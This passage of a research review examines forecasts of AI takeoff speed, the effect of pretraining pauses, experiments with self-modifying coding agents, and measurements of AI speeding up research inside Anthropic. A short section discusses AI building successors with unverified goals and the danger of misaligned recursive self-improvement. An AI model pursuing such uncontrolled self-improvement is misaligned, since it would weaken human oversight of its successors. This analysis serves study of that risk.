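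Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues has an equation for the number of candidate architectures, the chance that one works or the compute needed to test it. Such an equation would fit naturally into the model with separate algorithms. A₁ could stand for architecture and grow in rare jumps, each using a certain amount of experimental compute. Takeoff speed would then depend on how often the jumps came and whether AI researchers could speed them up.

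## What do takeoff forecasts assume about self-modification?

To turn a growth equation into a date, a forecaster has to choose a starting point, such as AI that can do all of a company's coding, and an end point, such as AI that surpasses the best experts at everything. The forecast depends on how far apart the two points are and how quickly AI advances from one to the other.

### Distance divided by speed

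Tom Davidson built a detailed model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. Takeoff in the usual sense begins at roughly that later point.

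Davidson used effective compute to measure the distance between AI that can do a fifth of all tasks and AI that can do all of them. In his model, effective compute is software quality multiplied by the computation a dollar buys and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

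If human investment alone raised effective compute tenfold every two years, covering this distance would take eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, raised the estimate to 12 years. Letting AI automate a growing share of research and of the wider economy cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs, and the median fell to about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. He expected the next stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year, because AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold.

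The report's median date for human-level AI was 2043. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a group that studies AI timelines.

Two members of that group had earlier estimated how many years each step would take human researchers with a fixed supply of chips, in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). They then divided each estimate by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help.

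| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The multiplier rises exponentially during each stage. If it goes from m₁ to m₂, a stage that would take people T years takes

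T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The second stage takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years. The whole takeoff compresses more than a century of human research into a median of about one year. The uncertainty is enormous, with the 80 percent interval for the 95-year figure running from 2.4 years to a million.

The multipliers rest mostly on judgement and small surveys. One estimate behind the figure of 25 starts by assuming that every researcher runs 30 times as fast. This speeds up progress only sevenfold, because each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then roughly halve the total because copies of one AI share blind spots, which leaves 26. Another breakdown gave 417, but they set it aside because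 it felt too high.

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to multipliers of this size. Amdahl's law also underlies Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that better choices can also improve research. If AI picks experiments that are five times as informative, progress is five times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before.

In a comment on *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's Law*, its author conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at nearly every research task, including any that would otherwise slow it down. This answers the objection to the multipliers but makes the milestones harder to reach, so any underestimate would now be in how long humans alone would take to reach them. The author still doubted those estimates, especially for the early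 stages.

### A speed that depends on research taste

Davidson and Houlden assume that AI can already do all AI research, then simulate its progress on fixed hardware. They use the growth model with AI researchers but have the return to research fall as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration eventually ends. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' progress does.

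To illustrate such gains, Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He suggests that a million-fold gain in efficiency might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden call their own model "extremely basic" and do not put much faith in its specific numbers.

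The distance to the limits of efficiency is among the weakest inputs. Davidson interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. In a reply to comments, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulation, which would make very large explosions more probable.

The AI Futures Project objects to how Davidson and Houlden measure progress, which is mainly by how much less computation new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued for also measuring how much more computation old algorithms would need to match a new system. The second number may be far larger, since a chess champion could study for a billion years without matching the best chess program. Gundlach's comparison of LSTMs with Transformers supports their argument, although the Transformers' gain depended on growing hardware.

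The AI Futures Model tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In its three stages, AI first takes over coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves software without people. Progress depends on human and AI labour and on computing power for experiments and training.

Once AI does all the research and only its research taste improves, the speed of takeoff depends mainly on how long each doubling of the progress multiplier takes compared with the last. That depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before. In the AI 2027 supplement, each took about 30 percent less time. If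 the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 26 months in the first case and just over three months in the second.

The doublings got shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. Most of the difference from the supplement came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste in experiments improves. The AI Futures Project based this estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, because choosing good experiments may be unlike the skills those measures cover.

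### Four revisions in a year

The December 2025 version also corrected errors in the group's forecast of when AI would automate coding. The AI 2027 version had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to research, had left out computing power for experiments, and contained a bug that overstated how much early AI would help researchers. With these and other changes, the median date for a superhuman coder moved about three to five years later. Lifland's settings gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and he raised this to 30 percent after considering factors outside the model.

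The next revisions brought the dates forward. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By August, the three forecasters' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated that real progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the group's original scenario, and the August estimate was 70 to 90 percent.

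METR estimated that AI was already making Anthropic's progress much faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's report as a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of that acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. All the forecasters now expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

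One of the new forecasts by Lifland and colleagues keeps the old model but uses only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. Its median date for full research automation is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight than its precision suggests because it comes from a small set of simulations with unusual input values. If the model failed because its equations are wrong, selecting those simulations would not fix it. Lifland and colleagues considered whether the inputs or the equations were at fault but reached no firm conclusion.

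Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this problem. In December 2025, he trusted the model's forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of dates, and he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs.

### Six assumptions compared

The table compares what the four models assume about self-improvement. The AI Futures column describes the August 2026 version, which the November forecast reuses.

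| Assumption | Davidson (2023) | Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI 2027 supplement (2025) | AI Futures Model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Software, chips and spending, within the current paradigm | Software, on fixed hardware | Software, on fixed hardware | Software, while computing power also grows |
| Who changes it? | People, with AI taking over more tasks | AI alone | AI coders under human direction, then AI alone | People and AI, then AI alone |
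| How long before a gain reaches the next system? | No delay | No delay | Almost no delay | The length of a simulated training run |
| Does research skill carry over to other abilities? | Yes, since effective compute drives both | Yes, by rough judgement | Mostly, with some extra work | Yes, by a very rough conversion |
| Do returns survive a new architecture? | Not covered | Yes, one curve up to the limits of software | Yes, with a 30% chance that the first step needs a scientific advance | Yes, with no separate curve for architectures |
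| Will AI build a successor whose goals it cannot verify? | Yes, implicitly | Yes, implicitly | Yes, implicitly | Yes, implicitly |

In all four models, self-improvement means building better successors. None of the models requires an AI to edit its own weights or understand its own workings, so they fit current practice better than Yudkowsky's seed AI does.

The assumption about other abilities affects what the forecast date means more than it affects the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that going from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence takes about half as much improvement as going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They expect most research skills to transfer, especially if AI trains on tasks that teach general skills. If progress stayed narrow, as Cunningham and colleagues consider possible, AI research could speed up on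 schedule while superintelligence in other fields came much later.

Takeoff speed depends heavily on the supply of computing power. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting a company's research and training compute to a tenth would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the stricter assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on labour, which would rule out a software-only takeoff. Under this assumption, extra AI researchers do not speed up that progress, and halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

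In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training run, and the training delays made takeoff somewhat slower in its model and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gives a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential steps would prevent takeoff in under six months. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which would speed up takeoff, so the forecasters shorten their estimates to compensate.

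### What does a six-week delay cost?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026), Lifland reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company may lose its lead over a rival in six weeks even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

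In the model, the 42-day delay shrinks to two or three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Existing AI systems keep helping with experiments, and the improvements they find can go into the later training run. The main loss is the extra research the new AI system would have done if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

A simplified calculation shows how small that loss can be. Suppose research goes 1.7 times as fast with current AI as with people alone, and would go 1.8 times as fast with the new model. In six weeks without the new model, the company loses 42 × (1.8 − 1.7) = 4.2 days of research at the human pace, which it can make up in 2.3 days at the new speed. If the new model would instead double the speed from 1.7 to 3.4, making up the same delay would take 21 days.

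A result of two or three days therefore requires that no single pretraining run raises research speed very much, and that other gains, such as better post-training, keep arriving without a newly pretrained network. If dangerous capabilities depended on a new architecture that was ready for its first large training run, most of the six weeks could carry over to the final date.

The estimate also assumes research effort stays the same. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. This reassignment could delay dangerous capabilities more than the pause in pretraining does.

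Lifland's figures for a different policy, a waiting period, show how much depends on the length of each improvement round. Under this policy, a company may not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until a fixed time has passed.

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
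| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and they assume the wait applies throughout takeoff. The longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model. A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week pause in pretraining because it lengthens every round of improvement, while the pause happens only once.

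### New architectures and unverified goals

None of the four models has a separate rate for discovering architectures. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, the Forethought report that Davidson and Houlden build on, defines software to include architectures, training methods, data and scaffolds, and the growth model combines them all.

The AI 2027 supplement comes closest to treating new architectures separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 percent chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires solving a scientific problem, for example because the existing architecture and training method need too much data. They guess that people alone would take about five years to solve it. People working with AI would take six months, if AI speeds up research by a factor that rises from 5 to 25.

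This assumes that AI speeds up the search for a new architecture as much as it speeds up other research. If each candidate had to wait for large training runs, and the search therefore went only twice as fast as with people alone, it would take two and a half years. The 30 percent case would then produce a much slower takeoff than the forecast allows. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that far better architectures than today's neural networks probably exist, but their argument concerns how far improvement could eventually go and is little help in estimating how long the next discovery would take.

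The last assumption in the table receives even less attention. None of the models includes a stage where an AI checks whether its successor would share its goals, or refuses to build one because it cannot tell. The Löbian obstacle makes it hard to prove in general that a successor would share those goals, but an AI could rely on tests instead, or follow instructions to build the successor without considering the question.

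A two-week check on each new model before it could help with research would act like a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland estimates would delay full research automation by about two weeks. A check that took years would rule out a fast takeoff. Lifland thinks safety may require that long, since he does not expect people to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

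The forecasts leave out such a check because they describe what happens if companies go as fast as technically possible. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would be extremely dangerous. Halstead suggests that poor alignment could also slow progress directly, because researchers get less help from an AI whose work they cannot trust. If so, this would already be holding takeoff back, and better alignment would speed it up.

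## What have systems that modify themselves achieved?

The takeoff forecasts all assume that better AI speeds up the next improvement. Researchers can test this on a small scale with systems that change part of themselves or the methods used to build AI. The results depend on whether the system can change its scaffold, the code and methods that train a model, or the network's architecture.

### What counts as recursive gain?

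A system's score can rise without the system getting better at improving itself. The score could go from 20 to 50 through growing gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, or through shrinking gains of 16, 8, 4 and 2.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives an exact criterion. Suppose a system helps to build its successor. Let w_t(q) be the least work that generation t needs to make an improvement of size q, with a fixed allowance of outside information. There is positive recursive gain if

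w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q)

or if the successor can make a larger improvement than its predecessor could with the same work. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if this continues over several generations, with the same rules for measuring work and improvement throughout.

Each improvement is measured against the system that made it. Suppose an agent that solves 20 percent of a set of tasks spends ten hours building one that solves 28 percent. If the new agent reaches 30 percent an hour later, that is not yet recursive gain, because it has gained only two points. To count as recursive gain, it would have to gain about eight more points in less than ten hours.

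If work comes in whole steps, the number of steps needed for an improvement of a given size cannot keep falling forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, at most 999 later rounds can each take fewer steps than the one before. Any further recursive gain would have to come from larger improvements. This limit, like a minimum length for each round, rules out one kind of endless acceleration but still allows an enormous total gain.

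### A coding agent that edits its own scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system works like this:

1. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
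3. A fixed procedure uses the parent's test results to propose a new feature.
4. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. About a third of the gain on those 50 tasks was therefore specific to them.

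The language model never changed. The agents gave it better tools, such as one that replaced a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, with two rounds running at a time and each round taking roughly eight hours. An agent may need only seconds to edit its scaffold, but testing whether the edit helped takes much longer.

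Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. The ancestors of its best agent included two that had scored worse than their parents.

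The first control is good evidence for some recursive gain. The full system kept improving after the version with the fixed modifier had nearly stopped improving, which suggests that later agents were better at modifying agents than the original was. But the experiment did not measure how much work each generation needed for a comparable improvement. The same final score could have come from gains that grew for a few rounds and then shrank.

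### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding skill both to solve tasks and to edit its own code. An agent that gets better at coding tasks should therefore also get better at editing itself, but the same can't be expected of an agent that learns to review papers or write poetry. The procedure that proposes new features also stays fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes and makes changes into one program, and the system can edit all of it.

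On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the old one, the Darwin Gödel Machine. In other fields it improved much more. Over 100 rounds, its accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand reached 59 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new system's edits to its own improvement procedure may therefore have replaced this manual adaptation, but they did not clearly improve on it.

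The most informative experiment tested whether the system had learned to improve things in general. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had developed while working on paper review and robot training, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the part that makes improvements fixed and measured how much it could raise the grading score in 50 rounds.

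| Inherited from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0–13 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 points | 0–56 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 62 points | 55–66 |
| Both parts | 63 points | 54–63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. During the earlier runs, it had developed a memory and a way to track which changes helped. For example, it noted that the previous version had overcorrected and accepted 94 percent of papers, and it used this note to plan the next change.

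This is the clearest case of recursive gain among these experiments, because the later improver achieved far more in the same number of rounds. But the gain is less impressive than it looks. The initial grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so an improver that fixed the format would get a large gain at once. A program with a memory and more elaborate checks may also use more computation in each round, so fifty rounds may be more work for one improver than for another.

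It is also only a single comparison between an early improver and a later one. When Zhang and colleagues let the whole program keep changing for 200 rounds, the version with inherited improvements reached 64 percent and the version that started afresh reached 61 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The inherited improvements gave the system a head start but did not clearly raise its final score. Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

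### Can gains continue while the weights stay fixed?

Both systems use a fixed language model for reasoning. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask when this kind of improvement must level off. They call their answer the stationarity dichotomy.

Let V be the quality of the current version of the work, and let η_t be the smallest expected gain in round t. If V can never exceed a ceiling B, all the gains together can add up to no more than the room left at the start:

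η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + ... ≤ B − V₀

If quality has a ceiling, the gains must shrink towards zero in the long run. A system that starts at 20 on a scale that ends at 100 can gain at least one point per round for no more than 80 rounds. If every gain stays above some fixed minimum, quality will eventually pass any ceiling. This can happen only if the set of changes the system can make keeps growing, but a growing set is not enough by itself, because the new changes may bring smaller and smaller gains.

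Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions to apply this to a frozen model. First, a better scaffold can make new changes possible. For example, an agent might write a script that tests part of a program in isolation, then use it to check repairs it could not check before. Second, each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Under these assumptions, scaffold improvement can speed up at first but must eventually level off. The series of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points is therefore possible with frozen weights, as long as it eventually stops.

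Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine are consistent with a ceiling that depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues took the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run and tested it with other models. The scaffold solved 33 percent of tasks with o3-mini, 50 percent with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without the new scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 19 percent, so both the scaffold and the weights made a large difference. A different scaffold, however, might have raised any of these scores.

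As with Hutter's measure of intelligence, whether the gains shrink depends on the scale used. If an agent halves its failure rate in every round, its gains in percentage points shrink, as the theorem requires, but the average number of tasks between failures doubles each round.

It is plausible that each set of weights has a ceiling when an agent can only rearrange its tools. This is much less plausible when the agent can train another network, because the new network's weights need not share the old limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own training code, which would remove this restriction, but they left it for future work because training is so expensive.

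Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked for gains levelling off in practice. Agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, and the gains per round quickly shrank towards zero. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit (saved change) to the next. But the same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline may just be normal for programming projects. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed but not run the decisive test, which would hold the model fixed, add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gains per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve in many attempts.

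Their data are also relevant to growth models that count every copy of an AI as another researcher. They collected answers to the 55 problems from 30 agents of the same model family. On 23 of the problems, more than half of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. Copies that fail on the same problems each add less than another researcher would, at least when there is no other way to identify the right answer.

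### Kernels and training methods

Google DeepMind has used its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, to improve code for training Gemini, the models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. The agent's language models propose programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and a database supplies the best ones as starting points for further proposals. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

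Unlike the loops in the scaffold experiments, this one extends to the training of the model's weights, but its effect was small: a 100-day training run would finish one day earlier. The two percentages also imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. The larger saving was in labour, since AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. If engineers spend the time they save on other improvements, this could speed up progress more than the faster kernel does.

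A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. These gains are larger than 1 percent, but the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so it doesn't show whether the gains for AlphaEvolve's own models were larger or took fewer resources in the second year than in the first.

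In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) went beyond kernels to the methods that determine what a model learns. Their system reads notes on human research, designs an experiment, runs it and stores the lessons for later rounds. It found a way to clean pretraining data that raised the average benchmark score by almost 4 points and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 18. It also designed reinforcement learning algorithms that beat GRPO, a standard method, by up to 12.5 points on one set of competition mathematics problems.

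These discoveries matter more for takeoff than a faster kernel, because better data and learning algorithms could make the next model more capable. But the loop has no step that retrains the searching model with its own discoveries. Xu and colleagues argue that the system gets better at deciding where to search as its stored lessons accumulate. In their tests, the notes on human research mainly helped it progress faster at the start, while how it chose among its own past results had more effect on whether progress continued. These are improvements in the scaffold. It is still an open question whether a stronger loop would work, in which a better training method produces a model that is better at inventing training methods.

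### AI-designed architectures

Several of the same researchers had already built ASI-Arch, which designs network architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used it to search for better forms of linear attention. In an ordinary Transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the passage's length, while in linear attention it grows only in proportion to the length. The search narrowed the candidates in stages:

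| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 of 1,773 experiments beat DeltaNet, an existing design |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 105 of about 150 designs were the best of their kind |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 designs tested; the best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points |

The final networks were not trivial, but they were still small. Each took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, which is thousands of times less than the leading models of 2023. In the main results, Xu and colleagues compared them with other designs whose computation grows linearly with input length, not with an ordinary Transformer.

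The best design gained 0.97 points on average, nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a leading human design. But it gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and only 0.25 on six new ones. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by just 0.07 points overall. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, so differences of this size may partly be noise. The experiment is good evidence that AI can invent working architectures, but weak evidence that these are much better.

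The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more computing power reliably leads to more discoveries. However, each new design only had to beat the same baseline, DeltaNet, so the rise does not represent steady recursive progress. A hundred designs that are each slightly better than DeltaNet add up to much less than a hundred successive improvements.

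The search system also did not run on the architectures it discovered. Existing language models proposed the designs, and about half of the ideas came from a library built from roughly 100 human-written papers. To test for recursive self-improvement, a developer would have to train a frontier-scale model with one of the new architectures, then check whether that model found the next good architecture with less work.

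Newer searches have also mostly tested designs at small scale. *ASI-Evolve* reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and 0.97-point gain as the ASI-Arch paper, so the two papers count as one success. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes an initial design and marks the parts that a conventional search program may replace. The combination beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks, training each candidate on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The language model found strong designs quickly, but its progress then levelled off, and switching to the conventional search worked better than asking the model for more ideas.

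In another search, described in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent runs about 100 experiments of five minutes each. Because better training settings can easily be mistaken for a better architecture, the study includes a control in which the agent can tune only the training settings. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives competing designs equal training computation and warns that agents may raise benchmark scores without improving broader abilities.

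### Using the experiments in growth models

A growth model requires an estimate of how much easier the next improvement becomes when a system gets 1 percent better, and none of these experiments provides one. *Hyperagents* comes closest, but its starting improver had a median gain of zero, so a percentage increase cannot be calculated. ASI-Arch measured gains in benchmark points, which do not convert directly into savings in computation.

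Researchers could measure recursive gain by taking agents from rounds 0, 20, 40 and 60 of a run and giving each the same model and kind of task. They would then record how much computation each agent used to build a successor with 10 percent fewer failures. If the amount of computation kept falling, that would be recursive gain over several generations. If it fell once and then stayed level, the system would have found a better way of working but would not have kept accelerating.

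The scaffold results give modellers a reason to separate improvements to the scaffold around a model from improvements to the model itself. Suppose that each new model is four times as productive as the last and takes six months to build, and that scaffold changes double any model's productivity within two weeks but bring no further gain. After two years, four new models have raised productivity by a factor of 256 and the scaffold by a factor of 2. The scaffold would matter much more if the extra productivity made the next model arrive sooner or made it better. Modellers of takeoff who treat both kinds of improvement as one quantity could mistake the two-week gain for a lasting growth rate.

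A full measurement of recursive gain would not by itself give a takeoff time, because total work and elapsed time can move in opposite directions. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately. If the two can proceed in parallel, an improvement takes at least as long as the slower one. Suppose that over four generations, the human work needed falls from 200 hours to 100, 50 and 25, while the machine work rises from 10 hours to 20, 40 and 80. The elapsed time falls from 200 hours to 100 and then 50, even though each improvement takes more computation than the last. In the fourth generation, it rises to 80 hours because the machine work is now slower than the human work.

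## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

The experiments on self-modifying systems were small, so researchers need data from the companies that build frontier models to find out whether AI speeds up their development. Anthropic and OpenAI released some in 2026. The data are relevant to three claims: that AI is improving faster than before, that AI's own work is the reason, and that improvement would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. People often take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

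### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that it can trace to Claude, and the rest includes files that no person wrote. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026.

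Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. It is also a poor measure of progress in architecture, because the code for a new network design may fill only a few pages. An advance as important as the Transformer would hardly change the count.

Another Anthropic test is closer to research. The company collected 129 moments from work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It favored the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51 percent of cases. In April 2026, it favored the step from Claude Mythos Preview in 64 percent.

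Anthropic chose moments where the human had done badly, so the 64 percent figure doesn't show how often Claude makes better research decisions than people in general. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If one decision in ten is a wrong turn and the rest are strong, a model with these scores would beat the researcher about 24 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence of improvement, since both models were tested on the same moments. The sessions dealt with problems such as a training run that kept crashing, so they don't test whether Claude can invent a better network.

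Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic is unsure whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement needed to choose problems well. It suggests that if they can't, further progress may require replacing the Transformer.

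### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. In his simplest model,

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the increase in total output. If they spent half their time on coding and AI helps with nothing else, U = 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

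When researchers produce eight times as much code, the rise in their total output hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as planning and thinking, because they can change how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they move to other work as coding gets faster, so an eightfold increase means that an hour of coding has become about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend almost the whole day coding, and each hour needs to be only about four times as productive. Total output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

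The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 2. Engineers may also write code they barely need because writing it has become so easy. Kwa settles on about 2.5. Research also needs computing power, so he expects its overall pace to increase by less. He estimates that a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

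Surveys of researchers have problems too. The fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported with Mythos Preview was the median answer from 130 people polled in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, its coarse questions and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

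People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much, partly because the mix of developers and tasks in the study changed.
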